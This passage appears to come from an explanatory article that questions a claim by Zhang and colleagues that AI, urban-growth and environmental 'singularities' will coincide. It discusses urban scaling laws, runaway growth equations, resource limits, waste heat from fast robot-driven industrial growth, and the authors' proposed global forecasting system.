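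The urban part comes from research by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and others on how cities grow. Many of a city's outputs, such as wealth and inventions, rise faster than its population:

Y ∝ N<sup>β</sup>, with β > 1

Here Y is output and N is population. If β is 1.15, for example, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. Larger cities therefore produce more per person, which helps them grow faster. In the simplest version, growth follows the equation for a runaway, with β in place of p, and reaches infinity at a definite date. A major innovation can postpone that date by starting a new period of growth, but each new period is shorter than the last.

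A growing economy uses more energy and materials, which adds to emissions and waste heat and could push the climate past tipping points. AI contributes through the electricity that data centres use.

Each part draws on serious research, but little evidence supports the claim that the three would coincide. Zhang and colleagues themselves call a link between the AI and urban singularities "plausible—though not established", and offer no model or data to test it. Without a strong link, a coincidence would be surprising. Three dates picked independently and at random from the next 150 years would all fall within 25 years of one another only about 7% of the time.

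The urban equation does not give a useful date either. With β at 1.15 and initial growth of 2% a year, its solution reaches infinity after about 333 years, and with β at 1.25, after 200. The theory also seems to make a coincidence less likely, because advanced AI is the kind of innovation that would postpone the urban singularity. The next urban singularity might then come sooner, but after the AI singularity rather than with it.

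Trends that affect each other can also cut each other short. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera that combines population, technology and natural resources. Growth accelerates at first, and its later course depends on which limit it meets. If resources run out early, population levels off and probably declines. In that case, an environmental crisis would prevent a technological singularity.

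A better case for linking AI and the environment is that AI could cause the environmental break. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots that build more robots to cause extremely fast industrial growth. Human energy use now equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 2% growth a year, it would take some 230 years to reach 1%, but if energy use doubled every year, it would take less than seven. If that energy came from fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On this account, the technological break would soon cause the environmental one, without the need for a separate urban singularity.

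Zhang and colleagues mainly want to build a worldwide forecasting system in which people and AI programs register predictions, which simulations then combine. A user could ask, for example, about the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. The system could help test their own hypothesis, since it would record how forecasts about AI, cities and the climate depend on one another. But they don't plan to have the simulator that would combine forecasts from different fields until five to fifteen years from now, which may be too late to help with AI. They also warn that a gloomy forecast could cause panic and a scramble for resources if people trusted it, so the system might itself help set off a social break.
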